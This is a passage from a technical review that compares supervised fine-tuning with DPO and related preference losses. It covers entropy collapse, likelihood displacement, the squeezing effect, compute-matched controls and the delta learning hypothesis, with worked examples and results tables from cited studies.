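| 5.8 | 0.120 | 0.187 | 0.481 | 0.185 | 0.413 | 0.888 |

More epochs raised the SFT score by about a quarter for Qwen and a sixth for DeepSeek, which stopped improving after 3.8 epochs. Qwen's chance of solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts hardly changed, so the extra epochs mostly made it more reliable on problems it could already solve.

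Much of the change inside a model comes well before the end of the first epoch. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on 2,000 mathematics problems and tracked its activations with a sparse autoencoder, which splits them into more interpretable features. In a late layer, the similarity of these features to their original values, where 1 means no change, fell to 0.79 after 400 problems and to 0.71 after all 2,000. These figures don't measure whether the model improved.

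### Lower entropy and the training that follows

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct on long mathematical solutions for about ten epochs. With plain SFT, entropy fell in steps, dropping sharply after each epoch. They call this entropy collapse and propose a loss that limits how fast the model can change. The loss divides a token's current probability by its probability a few steps earlier. Once this ratio exceeds a limit, typically 1.28, the token stops contributing to the gradient. With this loss, entropy followed a smooth curve.

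To test the effect on preference training, they then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on the chosen answers from UltraFeedback, using either plain or proximal SFT, and ran DPO on each resulting model. The scores are win rates on two sets of open-ended prompts, judged by a language model.

| SFT stage | AlpacaEval 2: after SFT | AlpacaEval 2: after DPO | Arena-Hard: after SFT | Arena-Hard: after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
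| Plain | 12.24 | 16.96 | 17.90 | 26.50 |
| Proximal, twice the steps | 11.95 | 19.26 | 17.40 | 30.20 |
| Proximal | 11.79 | 23.29 | 11.40 | 36.40 |

DPO reversed the order of the methods. Plain SFT gave the highest floor before DPO and the lowest score after it on both sets. Zhu and colleagues argue that plain SFT makes the chosen answers so likely, and the rejected ones so rare, that the model has little left to learn from comparing them during DPO. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of entropy, though, because the shorter proximal run also changed the model less overall, and doubling its steps made the result after DPO worse. Ren and Sutherland similarly found that the probabilities of nearly all the answers they tracked fell faster during DPO after ten epochs of SFT than after one. They attribute this to a "squeezing effect" of the DPO loss.

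Aphale and Liu then trained their code models with reinforcement learning from test results. For each problem the model writes eight programs, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If all eight fail, none scores above the average, so the group contributes no gradient. When each program has a chance p of passing, all eight fail with probability (1 − p)⁸, which exceeds one half once p is below 0.083. In one run, the Qwen model with 5.8 epochs of SFT fell to a pass rate of 0.02, at which about 85% of groups contribute no gradient.

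This explains why the model could not recover, but not why its pass rate fell. By the same formula, 19% of the 5.8-epoch model's groups were useless at the start, compared with 27% of the one-epoch model's, so the model that later failed had the better start. Low entropy may be the cause, but Aphale and Liu measured it only at the first token of each answer. The gap in the table is also based on each model's best score on 40 problems, with 20 samples per problem. In a final evaluation with 128 samples per problem, every Qwen model did worse after RL than before it. The one-epoch model ended at 0.597 and the 5.8-epoch model at 0.553. DeepSeek, which began with much higher pass rates, improved slightly at every depth.

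### Less varied answers

Entropy describes one token at a time. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared whole answers from six models of 8 to 14 billion parameters before and after SFT on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. They had each model answer the same prompt several times and scored how much the wording of its answers overlapped, from 0 to 100.

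On short stories, overlap rose from between 9 and 14 to between 22 and 25 in five of the six models. Quality scores, assigned by a language model out of 5, also rose, for example from 3.9 to 4.8 for a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model. In the sixth model, Qwen-3-8B, overlap fell from 24.9 to 22.3. This model had already been trained further after pretraining and still tended to reason step by step. On short instructions, overlap rose in all six models.

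Some of the lost variety was probably bad writing, but cross-entropy removed more than was needed for good quality. On the same data, a loss called GEM gave the Mistral model an overlap of 14.3 and a quality of 4.6 on stories, compared with 22.5 and 4.8 for cross-entropy. Klypa and Cherednichenko show that GEM amounts to applying cross-entropy to a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities. With strong sharpening, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.94 and 0.06, so the loss is already low while the model itself still gives the alternative a probability of 0.2. Their own loss, TOFU, also gives less weight to tokens the model already predicts well, and it reduced overlap to 12.7 at the same quality as GEM.

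When a problem has one right answer, a model that gives more varied answers is less likely to be right on a single attempt. On school mathematics, TOFU raised the share of problems that Qwen-2.5-Math-7B solved in at least one of several attempts from 81.7% to 88.0%, but the average success rate per attempt was only 46.8%, compared with 60.1% with cross-entropy.

### What causes a plateau

When extra epochs stop helping, the cause may be the loss, but it may also be repeated data or a badly chosen learning rate. If the learning rate shrinks towards zero, the last epochs barely change the model, and if it is too high, training can damage abilities the model already had. Rates also differ widely between experiments. Aphale and Liu used a rate twenty times the 5 × 10⁻⁷ that Ren and Sutherland used for their runs of SFT followed by DPO. Aphale and Liu kept theirs constant, so a shrinking rate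 cannot explain why DeepSeek levelled off, but a different constant rate might have changed where it did.

If new demonstrations help where further passes over the old ones do not, the problem is repetition. Feng and Yang's comparison of repeated and more varied question pairs is consistent with this. So are Zhu and colleagues' entropy curves, which fall in steps when the model starts to see the same examples again. The choice of new examples also matters. In *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Mathematical Reasoning?*, Kang and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model answered training questions correctly before it memorised their solutions. Collecting more examples like those with low accuracy was 1.5 to 2 times as data-efficient as adding examples at random.

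The case against cross-entropy is strongest when a different loss does better on the same demonstrations. Xie and colleagues found this with small models in mathematics, where weighted SFT far outscored plain SFT after a single epoch, before any demonstration was repeated. In Zhu and colleagues' mathematics experiment, by contrast, plain SFT on Qwen peaked after about four epochs and proximal SFT after about seven, but their best averages were close, at 47.99 and 46.98. The two methods differed more in how well they preserved the models' existing ability to follow instructions. Plain SFT cut Qwen's score from 73.94 to 54.42, while proximal SFT left it at 73.03. SPIN's gain is harder to attribute because SPIN changed the loss and added model-written answers at the same time.

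## What a preference loss adds, and how it can fail

A preference pair includes an example of a worse answer, which a demonstration lacks. DPO uses it to make a particular error less likely without also making synonyms of the right word less likely. But the DPO loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two answers compare. Training can therefore lower the loss while making the chosen answer less likely, and the lost probability can go to an answer worse than either.

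### From comparisons to a loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, combined a model of how people compare answers with the objective that RLHF already used. The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, supposes that every answer y to a prompt has a hidden reward r(y), and that people prefer y⁺ to y⁻ with probability

σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u))

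Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. RLHF trains the model p to maximise

average of r(y) over the model's answers − β × KL(p, p_ref)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model p_ref, and β sets the cost of moving away from it. Now define

p\*(y) = p_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. A little algebra turns the objective into β log Z − β × KL(p, p\*). Z doesn't depend on p, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when p equals p\*. So p\* is the best possible model. It reweights the reference model's answers by their reward. With β = 0.1, an advantage of 0.1 in reward makes an answer 2.7 times as likely relative to its rival as it was before.

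Nobody can compute Z, because it sums over every possible answer. But the formula for p\* also gives the reward in terms of the model:

r(y) = β log [p\*(y) / p_ref(y)] + β log Z

Both answers to a prompt share the same Z, so it disappears when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is β times the margin M:

M = log [p(y⁺) / p_ref(y⁺)] − log [p(y⁻) / p_ref(y⁻)]

The model therefore predicts that people prefer y⁺ with probability σ(βM), and the DPO loss is the negative log of that probability, −log σ(βM).

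DPO also uses a cross-entropy loss, but applies it to the outcome of a comparison, whereas SFT applies it to the next token. SFT can increase the margin too. In the earlier museum calculation, SFT on the right answer raised its odds over the wrong one from 1.7 to 3.5, a margin of 0.74.

### The gradient and its shrinking weight

Differentiating the loss gives

gradient = −β σ(−βM) × [∇ log p(y⁺) − ∇ log p(y⁻)]

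The bracket contains an SFT update on the chosen answer and a reversed SFT update on the rejected one. The factor σ(−βM) is the probability the model assigns to the wrong outcome of the comparison. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) points out that this factor starts at one half for every pair, because the model begins as a copy of the reference and the margin is zero. A pair that the reference model already ranks correctly therefore gets the same initial weight as one it ranks wrongly.

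The weight falls as the margin grows, though slowly when β is small. With β = 0.1, it is 0.27 at a margin of 10 and 0.05 at a margin of 30. At a margin of 30, the chosen answer's odds over the rejected one have already grown by a factor of about ten trillion. Even so, when Rafailov and colleagues removed the weight, the model could degenerate.

The weight never reaches zero, so whether training has a natural stopping point depends on the labels. If 73% of people prefer the chosen answer and the labels reflect that split, the average loss is lowest at βM = 1. Most datasets have only one label per pair, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows without limit, even if the real preference was weak.

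### The museum example with a comparison

Suppose a preference pair for model A, from the earlier example, ranks "closed" above "open". The SFT update on "closed" moves the logits of "closed", "shut", "open" and "purple" in the proportions +0.50, −0.40, −0.05 and −0.05. The reversed update on "open" moves them by +0.50, +0.40, −0.95 and +0.05. DPO adds the two updates, giving +1, 0, −1 and 0. The reversed update cancels the downward push on "shut".

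The table compares DPO with SFT on "closed" alone, with each step scaled so that the logit of "closed" rises by 1.

| Next word | Before | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| closed | 0.50 | 0.834 | 0.744 |
| shut | 0.40 | 0.110 | 0.219 |
| open | 0.05 | 0.028 | 0.010 |
| purple | 0.05 | 0.028 | 0.027 |

DPO gives "closed" a lower probability than SFT does, but the DPO model conveys the right meaning more often, 96.3% of the time versus 94.4%. DPO cuts "open" to a fifth of its original probability, while SFT cuts it to a little over half. "Purple" ends up with about the same probability under both methods, because the preference pair contains no information about it.

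DPO's advantage is about as small for model B, which swaps the probabilities of "shut" and "open". DPO reaches 87.7% and SFT reaches 86.2%, both up from 55%. SFT already pushes "open" down hard because model B makes that mistake often. The preference comparison changes the direction of training most when the serious error is rare and the synonym is common.

These calculations assume the logits can move independently. But a network shares parameters across words and answers, and most of DPO's failures arise from that sharing.

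### Training starts where the answers part

The log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Until the two answers differ, each token follows the same text in both, so its gradient appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and *TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows that these terms cancel exactly.

If DPO trains on a pair that prefers "The museum closes at 4 on Sundays" to "The museum closes at 6 on Sundays", the shared opening "The museum closes at" contributes nothing to the update. In the earlier example, SFT doubled the wrong answer's probability by making this opening more likely, but DPO has no such direct effect.

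The words "on Sundays" are also the same in both answers, but they follow different text, so their gradients may not cancel. DPO makes them more likely after "4" and less likely after "6", though neither change affects whether the answer is right. Fodeh and colleagues extract structured records from text, and in these records brackets and field names far outnumber the labels that determine correctness. Much of the DPO update can go to those routine tokens, so DPO is also subject to the dilution that affects SFT.

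This may be part of the reason *SEAlign*'s software agents did so much better with DPO on critical pairs than on whole trajectories. The two actions in a critical pair share their history, so the update mostly reflects the decisive choice. Whole trajectories may diverge early and then differ in thousands of tokens that don't affect success.

Cancellation also means that if SFT left the model unsure of a token that both answers share, DPO does nothing directly to fix it. Fodeh and colleagues therefore add an SFT-like term for tokens in the chosen answer whose probability is below 0.87. On one of their two datasets, lowering that threshold to 0.25 reduced the main labels' F1, a score that balances missed labels against false ones, from 80.5 to 61.6. Their models had already been through SFT but still needed something close to cross-entropy during preference training.

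### ORPO, SimPO and KTO

Several other losses alter the recipe. Two of them use the average log-probability per token of an answer, written here as a(y).

ORPO, from Hong and colleagues, adds a comparison to the SFT loss:

ORPO loss = SFT loss on y⁺ − λ log σ(log odds(y⁺) − log odds(y⁻))

Here odds(y) = P / (1 − P), with P = exp a(y), and λ sets the strength of the comparison. ORPO drops the reference model and the separate SFT stage. Because the SFT term remains, training still raises the probability of the opening the two answers share.

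SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in 2024, also drops the reference model:

SimPO loss = −log σ(β a(y⁺) − β a(y⁻) − γ)

SimPO adds a target margin, γ, by which the chosen answer should lead the rejected one. Since there is no reference model, the weight of a pair depends on how the current model ranks the answers, so a pair that is already well separated gets little weight from the start. Averaging log-probabilities over each answer's tokens stops an answer from losing just because it is long, but tokens in a shared opening no longer cancel exactly. Each has a net weight of 1/(length of y⁺) − 1/(length of y⁻), which is negative when the chosen answer is longer, so SimPO then lowers the probability of the shared opening.

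KTO, from Ethayarajh and colleagues in 2024, drops the pairs. It needs only single answers with a label of good or bad:

KTO loss for a good answer = λ_good × [1 − σ(β(s − z))]

KTO loss for a bad answer = λ_bad × [1 − σ(β(z − s))]

Here s is log [p(y) / p_ref(y)], and z is a baseline that estimates how far the model has moved from the reference on average. Training treats z as a constant. The two λ values weight good and bad answers. The gradient is largest when s equals z and shrinks as s moves away from z in either direction, so an answer already far on the wrong side of the baseline has little effect on training. This reduces the harm from mislabeled answers, but KTO also learns little from correctly labeled answers that are hard. In DPO, by contrast, the weight approaches one for a badly misranked pair.

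If the only label marks "closed" as good, KTO moves model A's logits in the same proportions as SFT, so it lowers the logit for "shut" too. It approximates DPO's update only if the data also label "open" as bad. The best-scoring variant depends on model size and training budget.

### An unseen answer can win

In the three-answer example from *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, an answer missing from the data could take probability even with a DPO loss of zero. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, put numbers on a similar case. Their reference model gives the first two answers a probability of 0.5 each and the third a probability of zero, and the only pair ranks the first above the second. If a is the trained model's probability for the first answer and b its probability for the second, the loss is

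log(1 + (b/a)^β)

The DPO loss is zero whenever the rejected answer has zero probability and the chosen answer does not. A model that gives the chosen, rejected and unseen third answers probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 therefore has zero loss, even though it makes the unseen answer nine times as likely as the chosen one. PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm commonly used in RLHF, cannot produce this model, because the KL penalty is infinite for any answer that the reference model never gives. More generally, Xu and colleagues prove that every solution PPO can reach also minimises the DPO loss, but the reverse does not hold.

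*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit in DPO through the reference model. This is true of the derivation, but the final loss compares the trained model with the reference model only on answers in the preference pairs. PPO samples new answers during training and applies the KL penalty to them.

The example shows which models have zero loss, not where training leads. If the three logits could move independently, DPO would raise the first, lower the second and leave the third unchanged, and the model would end with probabilities of 1, 0 and 0. Xu and colleagues therefore also trained small networks on eight prompts with eight possible answers each, using pairs that covered only some of the answers. With parameters shared across prompts, DPO raised the probability of some answers that were not in the pairs, in one case from 0.11 to 0.23.

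*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to the rejected answer. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. If training lowers these to 0.2 and 0.01, the ratio of chosen to rejected rises from 4 to 20 and the loss falls, even though the chosen answer's probability has halved. The remaining 0.79 is now on answers that nobody compared. The paper notes that the derivative of the loss with respect to the rejected answer's probability grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

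That derivative exaggerates the imbalance, because training changes logits, not probabilities. The logit gradients are still unbalanced once the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers have diverged. A chosen token with a probability of 0.95 gets an upward push proportional to 0.05, while a rejected token with a probability of 0.05 gets a downward push proportional to 0.95. As training succeeds, it increasingly pushes rejected tokens down rather than chosen tokens up.

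### Likelihood displacement

During preference training, the chosen answer can become less likely even though the loss falls. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the probability goes to equally good answers, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

Earlier researchers had blamed displacement on long answers, large datasets or limited model capacity. To rule these out, Razin and colleagues used one-token answers and ran DPO on a single prompt. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. Before DPO, each model had one epoch of SFT on the chosen words. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen word's probability, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

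| Model | Pair | Probability of the chosen word | Words that gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes, and other forms of No |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah, and other forms of No |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, and other forms of Sure |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of Yes |

The last row is harmless, although it looks the worst, because "yes" means the same as "Yes". The real failures occur when the paired words have similar meanings.

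This happens because each logit is the dot product of a word vector and a context vector. When the chosen and rejected responses are one word each, DPO moves the context vector in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's vector. The subtraction cancels whatever the two word vectors have in common.

Suppose word vectors have two coordinates, one for disagreement and one for mildness, with "No" at (1, 0), "Never" at (1, −0.5) and "Yes" at (−1, 0.5). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0, 0.5), so they differ only in mildness. Moving the context vector in that direction leaves the logit of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" and raises that of "Yes" by the same amount. If the model starts with probabilities of 0.70 for "No", 0.20 for "Never" and 0.10 for "Yes", a step of 8 times that difference changes them to 0.48, 0.02 and 0.50. "No" is now 26 times as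 likely as "Never", up from 3.5 times, as the DPO loss requires, but the most likely answer is now "Yes", which has the opposite meaning.

SFT on "No" with the same vectors and step size gives 0.81, 0.19 and 0.01. It hardly separates "No" from "Never", but it makes the model disagree more reliably. Disagreement is the more important part of the meaning here, and the preference comparison discards it.

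For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score called CHES. They add up the model's context vectors along each answer, take the dot product of the two sums and subtract the squared length of the chosen answer's sum. They then trained models on subsets of 512 pairs with different scores. The higher a subset's score, the more probability its chosen answers lost, while chosen answers in low-scoring subsets gained probability.

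Razin and colleagues ranked pairs of answers by edit distance, the number of token changes needed to turn one answer into the other, and found that it did not predict displacement. At almost every level of edit distance, the chosen answers became more likely on average. This result conflicts with a common account, repeated in *GAW-PO* (2026), that displacement occurs especially when the answers differ in only a few tokens. A one-token difference between "4" and "6" may therefore be safe if the model represents the two answers differently enough.

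The same study shows how displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each write two answers to unsafe prompts, then trained them with DPO to prefer refusals. Both models already refused most of the time, so in more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals and a reward model chose the preferred one. These pairs resemble "No over Never". After training, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama.

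DPO improves general instruction-following in many other experiments, so Razin and colleagues infer that displacement is often benign in that setting. A fall in the chosen answer's probability is a reason to examine the model's outputs, but doesn't by itself show that the model got worse.

### The squeezing effect

Displacement can also come from pushing down an answer that is already unlikely. A reversed SFT update lowers the rejected token's logit and raises every other token's logit in proportion to its own probability, so the most likely token gains the most.

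Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, and training pushes the last token down with a step of size 5. The probabilities become 0.89, 0.10, 0.01 and almost zero. The second token loses two thirds of its probability, even though training pushed down only a token that started at 1%. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect, and they use it to explain why running DPO for too long can make even the desired answers less likely.

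At the position where the two answers first differ, the update on the chosen token offsets the effect, as it did for "shut" in the museum example. Later positions in the rejected answer get only the reversed update, and parameter sharing can spread the effect to other contexts. A chosen answer that is not among the model's most likely answers then loses probability along with the other less likely ones. If the rejected token is itself the most likely, the reversed update shifts probability from it to the alternatives, as intended.

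Ren and Sutherland therefore propose running SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected ones are less unlikely when DPO starts to push them down. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) extends the analysis to reinforcement learning that compares a group of answers, where lowering the probability of wrong answers can similarly hold back the right ones. The proposed fix is to avoid penalizing the tokens in wrong answers where a penalty would do the most harm.

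It is useful to distinguish likelihood displacement from the squeezing effect, although *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* treats them as two names for one phenomenon. Displacement is the outcome, in which the chosen answer becomes less likely. Squeezing is one cause. Another is the loss of shared meaning when a model is trained to prefer "No" over "Never", which can happen without an unlikely answer.

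### Adding cross-entropy back

The simplest remedy is to add the SFT loss on the chosen answer to the DPO loss:

loss = DPO loss + α × SFT loss on y⁺

Meta added this term when training Llama 3 in 2024, with α = 0.2. It directly penalizes any fall in the chosen answer's probability. It also trains the model on the opening tokens that the chosen and rejected answers share, which cancel out in the DPO loss.

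The right SFT weight, α, is hard to choose. The total upward push on log p(y⁺) is βσ(−βM) + α. The first term, from DPO, shrinks as the margin M grows, while α stays constant, so late in training the model mostly undergoes SFT on the chosen answers. With the common settings β = 0.1 and α = 1, Cho and colleagues calculate that the SFT term is at least ten times as strong as the DPO term throughout training, and they warn that it can pull the model far from the reference.

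Their calculation sums the SFT loss over tokens. If the loss is instead averaged over a 100-token answer, α = 1 gives each token an SFT weight of only 0.01. The DPO weight starts at 0.05 per token and falls below the SFT weight only when the margin passes about 22. A reported α is therefore of little use for judging the balance between the two losses unless we also know whether the SFT loss was summed or averaged.

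In the refusal experiment, adding an SFT term prevented the drop in refusals, but training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusals more. Much of the problem came from pairs that contained no information about refusing. Cross-entropy can limit the damage from such pairs without making them informative.

Other remedies change the preference loss itself. *DPO-Shift* (2025) raises the chosen answer's probability but reduces its margin over the rejected one. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* replaces the KL divergence in the objective and identifies a condition that any replacement must meet to prevent displacement. Cho and colleagues mix the reference model's probability into the rejected term, so that pushing the rejected answer's probability towards zero no longer keeps lowering the loss. With a single pair, their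 loss is lowest when the chosen answer has a probability of one, which is also the result SFT on that answer would reach.

Keeping the probability of the chosen answers high does not protect all of the model's other abilities. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) measured what a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model lost during DPO with an SFT term of weight 0.5. Yuan trained the model with LoRA on 549 preference pairs about company filings, using a version of DPO that averages over tokens, and repeated the run with eight random seeds. Most pairs ranked a long, detailed analysis above a shortened one with the numbers and dates removed. The others ranked a correct call to a software tool above a call to the wrong tool.

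| Task | Accuracy before DPO | Accuracy after DPO | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting three fields from a filing | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.55 |
| Writing a tool call | 98.75 | 95.23 | −3.52 |
| Sorting a query into one of five categories | 93.75 | 63.59 | −30.16 |

The chosen answers ended about as likely as they began, so the SFT term seems to have worked as intended. At least 96% of the margin came from making the rejected answers less likely. Yet the model became much worse at sorting queries, a task that none of the pairs covered. Halfway through training, it often invented category names based on the query. It did this less often later, but wrong choices among the real categories kept increasing.

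Lack of coverage cannot fully explain the declines, because no pair covered field extraction either, and the model kept that skill. Yuan suggests that the sorting task suffered most because its one-label answers are least like the long analyses that the pairs rewarded, but three tasks are too few to test this. Yuan also ran no version without the SFT term, so the declines could come from the DPO updates, from the SFT term pulling the model towards long analyses, or from both.

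## Comparisons that use the same data for both methods

A model trained with SFT and then DPO has had more training than one trained only with SFT, often on better answers. An experimenter has to give SFT the same advantages before crediting a higher score to the preference loss. Both methods should start from the same model, use the same prompts, and get similar compute and hyperparameter tuning. SFT should also train on the answers that DPO treats as chosen, so that the rejected answers are the only data that DPO has and SFT lacks.

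The starting model matters because DPO can reverse the ranking of two SFT models, as it did with plain and proximal SFT. *Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026) describes a similar case from model development in which the weaker SFT model ended up far ahead.

### Equal epochs are not equal compute

A model computes the probabilities of an answer's tokens in a forward pass and the gradient in a backward pass, which takes about twice as much compute. If a forward pass on one answer takes 1 unit of compute, SFT takes about 3 units per prompt. DPO runs both passes on two answers and also runs the reference model forward on each.

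| Method | Trained model | Reference model | Units per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| DPO | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| DPO with stored reference scores | 6 | 0 | 6 |

One epoch of DPO takes as much compute as about 2.7 epochs of SFT on the same prompts, or 2 epochs if the reference scores are already stored. Storing the scores saves no compute in a single one-epoch run, because the reference model has to compute them first. It does save compute over several epochs or when trying many settings.

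The count assumes that all answers are equally long, and real running times can differ from it. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) report in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that training an 8-billion-parameter model on 100,000 examples took 2 to 4 hours with SFT and 4 to 6 hours with DPO on the same hardware.

There is no perfect way to use the extra SFT compute. More epochs repeat the same answers, which can narrow what the model writes, and new prompts would give SFT data that DPO never saw. A reasonable compromise is to try SFT for different numbers of epochs and keep the best result. Geng and colleagues did this with one and two epochs and ran DPO for one, so SFT used 3 or 6 units of compute per prompt and DPO used 8.

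Two methods can receive equal tuning effort with different settings. In their first experiment, Geng and colleagues tried learning rates from 1 × 10⁻⁷ to 7 × 10⁻⁷ for DPO and from 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT. A single shared rate would probably have put one method at a disadvantage. Including the other settings they varied, they tried eight combinations for DPO and six for SFT.

### Continuing SFT as a control

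The most direct control is to continue SFT from DPO's starting model, using the same prompts and chosen answers. This measures how much of DPO's gain comes from further training on good answers.

In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) used continued SFT as a control for DPO on models that translate questions into formal logic and check them with a solver. SFT used records of successful attempts, and DPO paired successful attempts with failed or poorly supported ones. Accuracy per attempt was 58.5% after SFT, 59.1% after continued SFT and 60.3% after DPO. The share of problems solved in all four attempts rose from 40.9% after SFT to 44.0% with continued SFT and 43.9% with DPO. Continued SFT therefore produced a third of DPO's gain in accuracy and about the same gain in reliability.

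In the main comparison, on 37 benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 89.2% of problems in all four attempts after SFT and 91.7% after SFT followed by DPO. Without a continued-SFT run on those benchmarks, we can't tell how much of the 2.5-point gain came from the preference comparisons.

Continued SFT can also make a model worse. In *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open language models, further SFT on answers from Qwen3-32B lowered the score on every task. DPO improved the model when it used the same answers as chosen responses and answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter model as rejected ones. Poor answers are unlikely to have caused the drop, since Qwen3-32B outscores Olmo's SFT models on most tests. When continued SFT does harm, DPO also has to beat the model with no further training, because it could outscore the SFT control without improving the model.

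### Longer answers can win without being better

Language models that act as judges tend to prefer longer answers. Suppose two models write equally good answers, but one writes the longer answer on 80% of prompts. If the judge picks the longer answer 60% of the time, the wordier model wins 56% of comparisons. A method that only lengthens answers can therefore appear to improve them.

A bias toward long answers can also enter through the training labels. Geng and colleagues labelled the same set of answers in two ways, either asking GPT-4o which answer was better or choosing the larger model's answer. The model trained on GPT-4o's choices wrote answers about 200 characters longer and did worse on AlpacaEval 2, which corrects win rates for length. Geng and colleagues think GPT-4o's preference for long answers is the likely cause. Across 11 benchmarks the two models were close, scoring 62.9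 with GPT-4o's labels and 63.4 with the larger model's answers preferred. Geng and Lambert also list length bias among the data problems they met while applying this research to Olmo 3.

Length bias is a smaller concern in the rest of Geng and colleagues' work. Most of their benchmarks have answers that a program can check, and their preference pairs do not favor longer answers. In their best dataset, chosen answers averaged 709 tokens and rejected answers averaged 777.

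### Learning from answers no better than the model's own

Geng and colleagues asked whether a model can learn from answers no better than those it already writes. They call the quality gap between the chosen and the rejected answer the delta. Their "delta learning hypothesis" is that for some pairs, SFT on the chosen answers fails to improve the model or makes it worse, while preference training on the pairs teaches it to write better answers than the chosen ones.

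One study removed from UltraFeedback every answer by a model rated near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in a public ranking. The best remaining model was Vicuna-33B, an older system. The study trained two Llama models on the filtered data, either with SFT on the chosen answers or with DPO on the pairs. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, truthfulness, coding and instruction-following.

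| Model | Before training | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

DPO finished 8.4 points ahead of SFT overall on the larger model, mostly because SFT lowered the model's score by 7.8 points, while DPO raised it by only 0.6. The drop from SFT varied by benchmark. On IFEval, which tests whether answers obey precise instructions, SFT cut the larger model's score from 78.2 to 59.9, while DPO raised it to 81.1. On the coding benchmark, both methods lowered the score slightly, and SFT finished 0.4 points ahead of DPO.

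#### Counting headings

The next experiment measured quality by the number of bold headings in an answer, which a program could count. Geng and colleagues had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write answers with an exact number of headings, and trained the same model on 16,384 examples. The test prompts asked for bold headings without giving a number.

| Training | Headings in the chosen answer | Headings in the rejected answer | Average headings afterwards |
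|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

SFT on answers with three headings taught the model to write fewer headings, because it usually wrote more than three. DPO on pairs in which three headings were preferred to two taught it to write many more, because the pairs, unlike the three-heading answers alone, indicate that more headings are better.

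Eighty-one headings is too many, and in one example from the trained model, nearly every word is bold. This counts as success only because the experiment defined quality as the number of headings. Anyone who wanted a readable answer would prefer the original six. The preference pairs favor more headings without setting a limit, since the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows. SFT does have a stopping point, but training on nine-heading answers still overshot, reaching 24.6 headings.

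#### A model's own answers against a weaker model's

Geng and colleagues also tested overall quality, because headings are a matter of form. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer 50,000 prompts greedily, always picking the most likely next token. They used these as the chosen answers and greedy answers from a related 3-billion-parameter model as the rejected ones. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct therefore never trained on a chosen answer better than its own.

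| Training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 63.9 |
| SFT on its own answers | 62.7 |
| DPO, own answers over the smaller model's | 64.3 |
| DPO, smaller model's answers over its own | 63.2 |

DPO raised seven of the eight scores but lowered the general reasoning score by 1.3 points. The average gain of 0.4 points is small, and the largest gain was 1.8 points on IFEval. In *Olmo 3*, repeated evaluations of the same model had a standard deviation of about 0.9 points on IFEval, so it would take several runs to be confident of the gain.

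Greedy answers contain only a model's most likely tokens, so SFT on its own greedy answers makes those tokens even more likely. If the answers were random samples from the model, each token would appear as often as the model predicted, and the average gradient would be zero. Geng and colleagues suggest that the model overfitted to the greedy answers at the expense of broader ability. SFT even scored below the DPO run that was trained to prefer the smaller model's answers, so imitation did harm here for some reason other than the quality of the text.

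### What the reversed controls establish

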